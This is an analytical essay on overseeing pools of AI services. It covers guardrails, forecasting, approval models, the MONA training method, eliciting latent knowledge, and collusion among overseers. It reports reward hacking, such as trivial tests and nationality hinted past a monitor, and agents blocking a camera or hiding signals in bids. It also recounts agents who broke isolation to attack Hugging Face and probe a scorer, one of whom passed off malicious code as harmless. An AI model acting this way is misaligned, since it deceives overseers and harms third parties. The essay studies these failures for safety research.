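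Checking actions in groups can raise the share of alarms that are real, but it can also delay more actions. Suppose the forecaster assesses 1,000 groups of 1,000 actions, the 10 harmful actions fall into different groups, and its error rates stay the same, which is a generous assumption. It then raises about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones. Each alarm holds up 1,000 actions, so about 20,000 actions wait instead of 10,000. Joint effects require some grouping anyway, and a good grouping would put together the services that share an aquifer or a power line.

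Better engineering can reduce these errors but not always remove them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves, for language models that can produce any finite text, that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For policies without such an algorithm, blocking everything forbidden means also blocking infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The paper also warns that blocking permitted outputs can itself create risk. For example, a forecaster that wrongly blocks a flood warning could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

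All this arithmetic treats the error rates as fixed. They would get worse if the services learned which proposals the forecaster tends to miss.

### How well AI systems forecast

Nobody has measured the 99 and 1 per cent in the example for a real forecaster of joint effects. There is good evidence about an easier task, forecasting public events. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

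In October 2025, the institute put superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, at 0.081 and the best language model at 0.101. It extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to the public. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so it would be unwise to rest the objection on the claim that they forecast worse than people.

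A better reason for doubt is that tournament questions differ from the ones the pool needs answered. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, a forecaster that gives every action a zero chance of harm misses every harm but still gets a Brier score of 0.00001, far better than 0.081. An average score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, and a pool would have to test that skill separately.

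Tournament questions are also mostly about what will happen, whereas the pool needs forecasts of what an action would change. Farmers pump more in dry years, and wells fail more often in dry years, so a model could predict well failures very accurately from the weather without capturing how much pumping contributes. It would then be wrong about what happens if the pumps stop. Forecasters answering public questions can also use news, past cases and often other people's forecasts. There may be none of these for a new service in a new combination.

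Feedback is another difference. Each tournament question eventually has an answer, and forecasters can learn from it. When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm, so a forecaster that is far too cautious may never get the evidence to correct itself. It could learn by letting some suspicious actions through, but that is a poor idea when the harm may be severe. (A published forecast can also change the outcome, which muddles the record further.)

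Small experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to suggest experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and to check those experiments for danger. In the table of three refill rates, it might recommend running a few pumps for a month and measuring the water level. This would cost little and could settle the question before all twelve services started. Such a trial works for an aquifer because a few pumps affect the water level in the same way as many, but on a smaller scale. Some joint effects appear only at full scale. For example, a power line might carry eleven pumps without trouble and fail when the twelfth is added.

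Finally, the organisers of a tournament write the questions. They decide which events matter, define them precisely and set a date for each answer. In the pool, somebody has to think to ask about the village wells. A language model could help by listing possible harms for the forecaster to consider. The list would very likely include the wells, since aquifer depletion is a familiar problem. It seems less likely to include a leak like the one in the hospital records, where each dataset looks harmless to its publisher.

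## Can a model of human approval supply it?

A forecaster needs a list of harms to look for, and people's past reactions are an obvious source. Reading local newspapers, for example, can teach someone that villagers object when their wells run dry. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposes that AI systems learn such things on a very large scale. This would produce an approval model, which predicts whether people would approve of a described action or event.

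### Learning what people mind

Drexler credits the idea partly to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has remarked that nearly all writing is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. The training material could include news, fiction, advice columns, court records, moral philosophy, films and CCTV footage. Developers could also challenge the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, then train the model on the ones it got wrong.

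A model of human approval would be a bounded service, because it takes in a description and returns a prediction. Developers could build it without building an advanced agent first. Other services would use its predictions as common-sense defaults and constraints. A service that designs a reservoir could assume by default that people don't want dead fish in it, without the client having to say so.

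An approval model could also help choose what a forecaster should forecast. Drexler points out that a model of what people approve of implies a model of what they regard as significant. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of impact used quantities like the air pressure in Dhaka, and few people would mind if that changed slightly. An approval model might suggest wells, jobs and medical privacy instead. This partly answers the complaint that somebody has to think to ask about the village wells.

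Drexler also expects such models to be better at predicting whether people would be concerned about something than whether they would ultimately approve of it. So when a model predicts concern but approval is uncertain, the service could ask a person. The answer would improve the model, and people would spend time only on doubtful cases.

### Approval of an event and the chance of the event

A formula shows why Drexler's distinction between predicting an event and predicting approval of it matters. For an action a,

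expected approval of a = Σₑ P(e | a) × approval(e)

The sum runs over the events e that might follow action a. P(e | a) is the probability of e if the service takes action a, and approval(e) is how highly people would rate e. The approval model supplies only approval(e), so the probabilities have to come from somewhere else, such as a consequence forecaster.

Suppose a plan has a 95 per cent chance of an outcome that people rate at 0.9, and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that they rate at 0. Its expected approval is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855. If the forecast leaves out the disaster, the good outcome's probability becomes 1 and the score rises to 0.9. If the approval threshold is 0.8, the plan passes with or without the disaster in the forecast.

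The approval model makes no mistake in this example. It would have rated the disaster correctly in both cases, but in the second nobody asked it to. Even in the first case, the plan passes because a scale from 0 to 1 can't go low enough to reflect how bad the disaster is. A disaster that scores 0 lowers the average only by making the good outcome less likely, so this plan would pass with up to an 11 per cent chance of disaster.

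An obvious repair is to let ratings go below zero, so that they reflect severity:

| Rating of the disaster | Score if the forecast includes it | Score if the forecast omits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.805 | 0.9 |
| −10 | 0.355 | 0.9 |
| −1,000 | −49.145 | 0.9 |

A rating of −10 is enough to block the plan, but no rating has any effect if the forecast omits the disaster. Rare disasters also need much larger penalties: if the chance were one in ten thousand, the rating would have to be about −1,000 to block the plan. It seems doubtful that ordinary records of human reactions could supply such numbers, since people use words like "terrible" for both a train delay and an epidemic. A designer could instead set a separate limit on the probability of disaster, as Bengio and colleagues do with their guardrail. The disaster would then not need an exact rating, but the designer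 would still need to know its probability.

The two factors aren't quite as separate as the formula suggests, because people judge actions as well as events. Most people disapprove of drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely, because they know it makes a crash more likely. A model trained on their reactions would pick up this knowledge indirectly. An approval model may therefore already contain a fair amount of forecasting about familiar dangers.

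A model of human approval would contain much less about unfamiliar combinations of harmless actions. Watering a field is harmless in itself, so the model might reasonably give each of the twelve irrigation plans 0.9, and give "twelve farms empty the aquifer" 0.1. Averaging or adding the twelve ratings would not produce the 0.1. To get that rating, somebody has to know about the joint outcome and describe it to the model.

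### Approval-directed agents

Another approach is to have people rate actions directly and leave the forecasting to them. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, describes a hypothetical AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

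In most cases Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so he can oversee many Arthurs with little effort. Arthur predicts the ratings of a hypothetical Hugh who is better equipped than the real one and can have hours to think about a tiny decision, powerful computers and a team of assistants. Christiano suggests improving the overseer and the agent together, perhaps with Arthur advising Hugh on how to oversee its successor.

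Hugh's ratings also need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano says that Hugh should probably give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, and should penalise a wrong crossing far more than needless caution. If a wrong crossing scores −1,000 and a needless detour 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and turning back about 0.9.

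This design still depends on a forecast, but Hugh now makes it. Christiano says the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of Hugh and Arthur is less able, so Arthur won't take an action that Hugh can't see is good. For the whole-system consequence gap, the more worrying case is an action that looks good to both of them because neither knows about the other eleven farms.

Giving Hugh longer to think may not fix this. Suppose that with a free afternoon he would telephone his neighbours, add up their pumping and get 120 units. Arthur has to predict the rating Hugh would give after those calls. Unless Arthur has the neighbours' figures, or some other reason to expect bad news, its best guess is that Hugh would approve of watering his own field. Christiano wants Arthur to consult the real Hugh sometimes when the stakes are high. That would help if Hugh then made the calls, but Arthur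 would first need some sign that the stakes were high.

Christiano argues that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will act half-heartedly instead of pursuing a distorted goal, and people will quickly notice. This is an advantage over an agent that hides its mistakes. It is less reassuring for slow joint effects, since a slightly careless irrigation service would produce good crops for ten years before anyone noticed a problem.

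### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it. Rohin Shah, who debated the services model with Dai, is the senior author. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. At least two of the steps are needed to earn the reward, and none of them is enough alone. This resembles the leak of hospital records, except that one agent takes all the steps, one after another.

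Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action, r is the reward and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes everything inside the square brackets and puts an approval term in its place:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and it must be made without observing what the action led to. The agent then has no incentive to use its first step to set up a trick for the second, because the second step's reward no longer affects how training adjusts the first. It can still plan ahead, but it learns to do so only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

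In the first experiment, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that passed them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage of the problem. Farquhar and colleagues ran both training methods ten times with the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it wrote tests with a list already in order and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on good tests it had never seen. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to start as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

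In the second experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make its decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The applications were synthetic, and the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and their nationality every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent using only cash flow could average 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

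The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the game. But it could use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. An agent that optimised only one step ahead, guided by approval, never learned to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

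These results are good evidence that an overseer's foresight can replace long-range optimisation in small, controlled settings, but weaker evidence that approval contributes much foresight. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the results stayed much the same. Most of the protection in that experiment seems to have come from the short horizon.

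### What MONA does for a pool of services

MONA works by removing an incentive, but in the hospital example none of the three publishers gains anything from the leak. Each would take the same step under MONA as under ordinary training, and each overseer would probably approve it. Similarly, the twelve irrigation services have bounded tasks that already keep them from planning far ahead, so any protection would have to come from overseers who know about the aquifer.

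Farquhar and colleagues also tested a setting with two agents, though they left it out of their main results. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of signalling to each other, including hiding information in the size of a bid, but never settled into stable collusion. Ordinary training and MONA both ended in competitive bidding, so the test could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The researchers thought their training setup was the most likely reason stable collusion never emerged.

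A variant of the loan experiment bears on the plan to combine an approval model with a forecaster. The researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting it decide on the loan, and using the reward for that decision. The agent quickly learned to hint at nationality again, although it was still optimising only one step. The researchers also consider an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden hints and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve without understanding why. An accurate forecast can therefore mislead the overseer if it predicts the reward instead of the events that people care about.

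An overseer who ignores outcomes is harder to exploit but may miss slow joint harms, which people often discover through their outcomes. The overseer could still study what happened in other valleys, and Farquhar and colleagues allow for approval based on entire research projects. But the overseer should avoid rewarding the agent based on the actual results of its own actions.

Training with MONA also makes a system less capable. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that baffled experts until after the game. A MONA agent would probably not have learned such a move, because no overseer would have seen its point beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with approval based on an expert's judgement of future rewards, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as one that copies the expert perfectly. But in early 2025 they thought the method was probably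 unnecessary for existing systems.

### A learned overseer

In the grid experiment, the approval came from a solution the researchers knew to be correct. A pool of services would need something closer to Drexler's proposal, a model that learns to predict approval from examples. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the same grid. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and another whether it belonged to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

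| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, and the third from Heath's own run. With learned approval the agent never cheated, but it failed at the task about 88 per cent of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His best run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most configurations only once. So it is unclear whether longer training would restore the agent's ability to do the task, bring back the cheating, or do some of both.

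His classifiers also learned from examples of cheating, so somebody already knew what cheating looked like. That is reasonable in a grid where the only trick is blocking a camera. But MONA is meant to help when the overseer can't recognise the bad behaviour, and a learned overseer has to work in those cases too.

### Approving of what can be seen

Overseers can only rate what they can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to pictures people like. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may represent the tampering, but the picture won't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report such information.

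The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and alter the cameras or leave a fake, and the video would look exactly as it should. In the formula, people supply approval(o(e)), where o(e) is the visible part of the event e. If a plan has an even chance of keeping the diamond or losing it to a thief who leaves a perfect fake, and people rate the sight of a safe diamond at 0.9, the plan scores 0.9. If they could see what had happened and rated the theft at 0, the plan would score 0.45. A better approval model wouldn't remove the difference, because it would predict the 0.9 more accurately.

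In the pool example, people who saw only the farms' harvests would sincerely approve and be wrong, even if no one had tampered with anything.

There is some hope of getting models to report this hidden knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects evidence that language models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right, and researchers have found signals inside models that predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. The paper proposes training a model under many qualities of oversight, from poor to ideal, and then asking it, once deployed, to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. If this worked, a forecaster might mention the falling water level without being asked.

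However, a designer can elicit only what the model has learned. An irrigation service that has never received its neighbours' meter readings has not learned the combined total, so it cannot report it. Better elicitation would therefore help most with a forecaster that already collects data from the whole pool, or with a general-purpose model that would identify the danger if given the figures.

### Whose approval?

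The examples so far have assumed that everyone would give the same answer. Suppose the aquifer plan affects 60 farming households, who rate it at 0.9, and 40 village households, who rate it at 0.1. The average is 0.58, so the plan fails a threshold of 0.8. The median is 0.9, so it passes. If each group has a veto, the plan fails because the village households' rating is far below the threshold. All three calculations use the same accurate predictions, and choosing one for an approval model means answering a political question.

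The training records are also biased, because some people write far more than others. Newspapers, court records and philosophy may contain thousands of opinions from people like the farmers' lawyers and very few from the villagers. Drexler recognises part of this difficulty when he says that an approval model for broad use must allow for the diversity of people's preferences and for how people approve or disapprove of one another's preferences. For example, a villager might accept that the farmers want larger harvests but object to their wanting somebody else's water.

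He also concedes that it may be fairly easy to say what people want from a self-driving car, but that the question may be intractable for tasks that could affect society widely. This is a large concession here, since the combined effects of the pool are about as broad as effects can be. Drexler still thinks that a concrete model of what people find acceptable could greatly reduce some of the classic problems, such as a system following an instruction literally in a way nobody wanted. That seems right, since nearly everyone would reject a plan to save water by closing the hospital, and a service that can predict this has a useful constraint even if it can't determine how much water the farmers deserve.

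His suggestion about concern may therefore be more useful here than a score for approval. If a forecaster describes the dry wells, an approval model only has to predict that many people would object, then refer the plan to someone with the authority to decide whether the harvest justifies the dry wells. The twelve farmers and the village could then negotiate a quota while the reserve still had water.

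## Can overseeing services watch the whole and stop it?

A quota works only if somebody checks the meters and can shut off a pump that exceeds it. Drexler would give much of this work to oversight services, which criticise, test or monitor other services and can raise an alarm or block them. A consequence forecaster has to predict a harm before it starts, but an oversight service can also detect one that is already under way, such as a falling water level.

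This helps a great deal when the harm is slow. The twelve irrigation services take 20 units a year from a reserve of 200, so a monitor that first measured the reserve after three years would find 140 units left. If the farms then accepted the quota of 8 units each, the reserve would regain 4 units a year and recover in fifteen years, and the wells would survive. But a monitor that detected the leak of hospital records the day after the third dataset appeared would be too late to protect the 90 patients.

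### Proposers, critics and monitors

Drexler models oversight on ordinary engineering, where teams compare several proposals, analyse a design in more than one way, send it out for independent review, and sometimes have one team attack what another defends. These checks require reviewers who are independent of one another. He thinks a pool of services would supply them, because developers would be building many separate systems anyway. He also expects such checks to keep working at any level of ability, since critics can be as capable as the systems they criticise.

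In Drexler's scheme, some critics would examine a system during development for goals or mechanisms that might lead it to harmful plans, and others would examine what it proposes to do. Design services would report possible failures and perverse consequences to users and regulators, and monitors would watch the finished products for behaviour nobody anticipated.

But somebody has to choose and pay the critics. Drexler warns that when AI systems compete for demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful. He suggests optimising advice for the results it would have if the client accepted it, which removes the adviser's reason to manipulate the client. Clients would still choose among advisers, though, and a farmer who wants an irrigation plan reviewed has little reason to hire the critic who always brings up its effect on the village wells.

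Drexler argues that oversight need not slow AI development, in response to a common worry that competition will push developers to drop oversight because it delays them. He distinguishes people who participate in a process, who work inside it and may delay it, from guidance and monitoring, which can happen outside the development loop. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means tracking such things as information flows and resource use so that somebody can intervene.

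Drexler's argument that oversight need not slow work down seems sound, but it covers only basic research on AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods. He explicitly sets aside applications that act on the world. An irrigation service is such an application, and a farmer could lose the crop if it were paused to check the aquifer. The argument therefore doesn't extend to the services that cause the problem here. Drexler also leaves open what misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should intervene.

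### The open agency model

In 2023 Drexler developed these ideas into the open agency model, in which an agency is more like an organisation than an individual. Someone states a goal in a prompt, and generative models propose many different plans, most of which the agency discards. Critics help select a plan. Task-focused agents then carry it out in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while monitors assess the results and guide revisions.

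The model describes roles and doesn't limit the ability of whatever fills them, so a single, very capable language model could in principle fill every role. Different components propose and carry out a plan, so the proposer has to write it in a form others can use. Drexler considers poor explanation a good reason to reject a plan. He argues that this division of work makes imperfect alignment less dangerous, because no single component decides on a plan, carries it out and reports on its success.

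If a water board asked an open agency for an irrigation plan for the whole valley, the agency would probably work well. Some proposers would suggest quotas, a critic would ask about the refill rate, and the board could start with a few pumps while a monitor watched the water level. But suppose each of the twelve farmers sets up a separate agency with five critics. Sixty critics then examine irrigation plans, but nobody has asked any of them about the aquifer. The open agency model describes how to organise work on a task that somebody has set, and in this case nobody has set the task of planning irrigation for the whole valley.

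Drexler comes close to this difficulty when he discusses dangerous agents. He wants many systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He doesn't think this requires a single dominant AI, but he concedes it may require "a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

### Forty treatments for cancer

Drexler's 2019 report contains a more detailed case study, on biomedical research. It responds to an example in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those instructions don't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere in laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. He answers that developers would not treat cancer research as a single task. Developing even one new treatment takes many kinds of expertise, so different systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model biology and manage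 projects. Physicians, regulators and legislatures would keep their present roles.

Kidnapping seems unlikely under this arrangement, but a joint effect is a harder test of it. Suppose forty teams each develop a good cancer treatment, and each treatment makes patients slightly more prone to infection, so physicians prescribe the same antibiotic alongside them all. If each treatment reaches 5,000 patients a year, the forty add 200,000 courses of the antibiotic a year. After some years, bacteria in the region become resistant to it.

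The systems that develop techniques and model tumours would probably not detect the problem, because their task doesn't involve bacteria in the wider population. The trials wouldn't reveal it either, because a trial with 500 patients uses 500 courses of the antibiotic, too few to have much effect on a whole region. All forty trials could therefore go well and be reported accurately.

Next, the services that manage projects and allocate money compare the proposals. Drexler expects them to consider costs and benefits to people as well as technical merit. This is the first stage at which one system examines many of the proposals together, so it might detect that they all rely on the same antibiotic. But ranking proposals mainly requires information about how they differ, and they have this reliance in common.

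Competitors and reviewers then look for faults. A rival firm has an incentive to expose weaknesses in another firm's treatment, but not this one, because its own treatment shares it. Competition among proposers therefore gives little protection against harms they all contribute to.

Drexler wants strong human oversight of investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, much of which the law already requires. AI systems would help by describing the likely consequences of each research proposal for people and pointing out whatever people would find concerning. An ethics board might then read forty clear and honest descriptions, each mentioning a small increase in antibiotic use. Patients and physicians would get excellent advice about the individual patient, for whom the antibiotic may well be the right choice.

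The health service has the best chance of noticing, since its records cover patients on all forty treatments and include infections that no longer respond to treatment. A regulator with those records could restrict the antibiotic or require alternatives. So the case may turn out fairly well, but mainly because medicine already has institutions that keep records on whole populations and have legal power over what physicians prescribe. An AI system could analyse the records sooner than people would, but the valley has no such records until somebody installs meters.

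A 2019 reviewer of the report found it hard to picture how services would handle the cancer example. The reviewer guessed that people would divide the request into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and reject any goal that was too hard to evaluate. This might delay a cure by hours or months, a delay the reviewer expected most people to accept. Rejecting such goals is sensible, but each of the forty treatments is easy to evaluate, so people would approve them all.

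The reviewer couldn't think of a realistic case in which such a delay would strongly tempt people to use a unified agent instead. Another reader suggested high-speed share trading, where people can't supervise each decision. Automated trading was a factor in the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour. An overseer of this kind of market has to be about as fast as the traders, so people can set rules in advance for halting trading but can't deliberate over each halt.

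### Would the overseers collude?

So far we have assumed that the overseers are honest. A familiar objection to using AI systems to check one another is that capable systems would cover for each other, and that any critics we added would join them. Drexler thinks this kind of collusion is fragile. His argument concerns question-answering systems, any of which might answer deceptively in pursuit of an unintended goal. He claims that a designer can combine such systems into a trustworthy whole by arranging the conditions they work under.

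One important condition is whether a single defector can spoil the plan. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, each has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing it, and one exposure is enough. The chance that at least one critic exposes it is about 97 per cent. Drexler also wants the critics to differ in their histories and objectives, make single decisions that others mostly can't observe, and have little information about the wider situation. He considers this practical and even natural, because diverse systems produce better answers, a fixed system with no memory of earlier problems is convenient to reuse, and each system needs only the information relevant to its own problem.

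However, some of the conditions that prevent collusion also prevent a critic from noticing joint effects. A critic that knows only the plan in front of it can't easily collude with others, but it also can't account for the other eleven pumps. If it forgets each problem, it can't notice that the water level has fallen every year. The designer could give one monitor a memory and data from the whole valley, but would then be relying heavily on that monitor.

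### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rough test of Drexler's conditions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

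| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | About 1,200 exchanged messages |
| The plan survives defectors | The plan fails unless everyone joins | The attack did not need every agent |
| Similar systems | Diverse systems | About 95% were copies of one model, and all had the same kind of task |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe | Several days of messages on a shared board, though agents saw only what others posted |
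| Common knowledge of the situation | Little common knowledge | Little at first, much more once the board existed |

Four of the five conditions that help collusion held at least partly, so the incident largely fits Drexler's account. The exception is the number of participants, but even that fits better than it seems to, because his concern is how many systems must take part for collusion to succeed. The 1,200 agents that took part were at most about 6 per cent of those OpenAI launched, and the rest could continue their tests without interfering. A large population may even have helped, since only one agent had to set up the message board.

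If a plan needed all of 700 agents, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plan would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. This attack did not need every agent. The LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, and the attack went ahead without it. Such a refusal protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

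Drexler's conditions do less to explain why agents would help one another to their own detriment. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her own view that the agents did not free ride and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This willingness had limits, since METR also describes an agent that proposed a risky experiment and then withdrew because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Still, many of these agents worked for their group's common good to the detriment of everyone outside it, unlike Parfit's fishermen, who ruin the lake because each leaves the common good to the rest. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate this, but if it explains the agents' behavior, developers who train models for teamwork may be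 making it harder to keep critics separate.

The incident did not try out the design Drexler recommends, because the agents were all taking a test, none had the role of critic, and nobody had given them opposing objectives. The effectiveness of safeguards was also outside the scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), so its findings don't show how well a good monitor would have done. They do weaken the claim that the right conditions are easy to arrange. OpenAI had intended the agents to be isolated, yet more than 50 of them were using the board within a few hours of the first message. Large groups of similar agents also seem likely to remain common, because copying a model is much cheaper than developing a different one.

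The agents also developed some oversight among themselves. They had conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, and often followed them. In one case, an agent announced a fairly consequential plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when none came. A human regulator may have similarly little chance to object if an automated notice arrives late on a Friday.

### Blind spots without collusion

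Critics can also miss the same thing without coordinating. The investigators had far more text than people could read in the time available, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model had accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that the copies often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading.

In one example, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The first copy to analyse the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it replied that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either copy was lying, though it could not rule out deception in general, so someone worried only about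 collusion would have counted these as two independent reviews.

In this case, people noticed the error because they read the underlying record and knew what a malicious change looked like. If every critic in the valley treated the refill rate as somebody else's concern, it would be harder to notice that they were all missing the joint effects. More critics help only if some of them have different information or a different assignment. Central coordination isn't a complete answer either. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a coordinator reduced the spread of errors but didn't improve the average result much.

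### Access to the whole

Even honest critics with no shared blind spots would need records. In the Hugging Face case, one company ran all the agents and gave investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But most of these appear to be missing a little activity, and some seem to end early, so METR estimates that it had only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. The twelve irrigation services may belong to twelve companies, none of which has to show its records to the others.

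Neumann and Singh describe this as a supply chain problem in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. One company may train a model, another host it, and a third add instructions, filters and a database before customers add their own settings. Each usually sees and controls only its own part. Auditors tend to test the original model or the finished application, so they can miss what happens in between.

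Neumann and Singh give the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service uses them to classify the situation as a crisis. Another model writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about a passing moment of stress. A test of any one component might find nothing wrong.

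One proposal is to supplement tests of the models with audits that trace effects from one component to the next and from one company to the next. Publishing a model's internal settings would help only partly, because the surrounding software may stay hidden. Agents that choose their tools while they work are harder to audit, because the chain of components may change each time and an earlier audit may no longer apply. The proposal is a direction for research, and auditors would still need access from every company involved.

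Following the supply chain would work better for the chatbot than for the aquifer. The irrigation services are connected by the water, not by data passed between them, so an auditor could trace every component of every service back to its supplier and never come across the other farms. The three publishers of hospital records share no supply chain either, until somebody downloads all three datasets.

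The provider of a shared foundation model might be one useful exception. If all twelve services run on the same model, its provider handles requests from the whole valley and could cut off any service. It would then have some of the access and authority that an overseer needs, without anyone having planned it. But to use them, it would have to inspect its customers' confidential business, and a thirteenth farm could choose another provider.

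### Who has the authority to stop it?

When many parties contribute to a harm, it can also be unclear who should have prevented it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He argued for asking what each person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

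In the valley, Thompson would examine the people who developed, bought and approved the services, rather than the services themselves. The farmer may not have known the total, the developer may not have known where the service would run, and the inspector may have had authority over only one permit, so all of them could have a fair excuse. It would therefore help to give somebody the duty to find out before anything goes wrong, and the power to act on the answer. Assigning blame afterwards wouldn't refill the aquifer, though it might encourage people to accept such a duty.

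*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, addresses oversight across many agents. It argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them general alone, which is close to Drexler's picture. The paper proposes that agents deal with one another inside controlled markets that are wholly or partly closed to the outside. These markets would have rules for transactions, audits, reputation records and oversight of the whole system.

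Such a market could give an overseer much of what the separate farms lack, including a common record and a point where transactions can be blocked. The operator could also charge for water to give each service a reason to use less. But somebody would still have to include the aquifer in the rules, and the operator would have no control over farms outside the market. If Wei Dai is right that dangerous services tend to arrive before protective ones, many services may be in use before anyone builds the market.

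The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Each provider has these duties for its own model. A provider could reasonably include foreseeable interactions with other companies' models in its assessment, but the duties don't appear to make anyone responsible for assessing a combination of models from different providers. If small models ran the twelve irrigation services, these duties might not apply to any of them.

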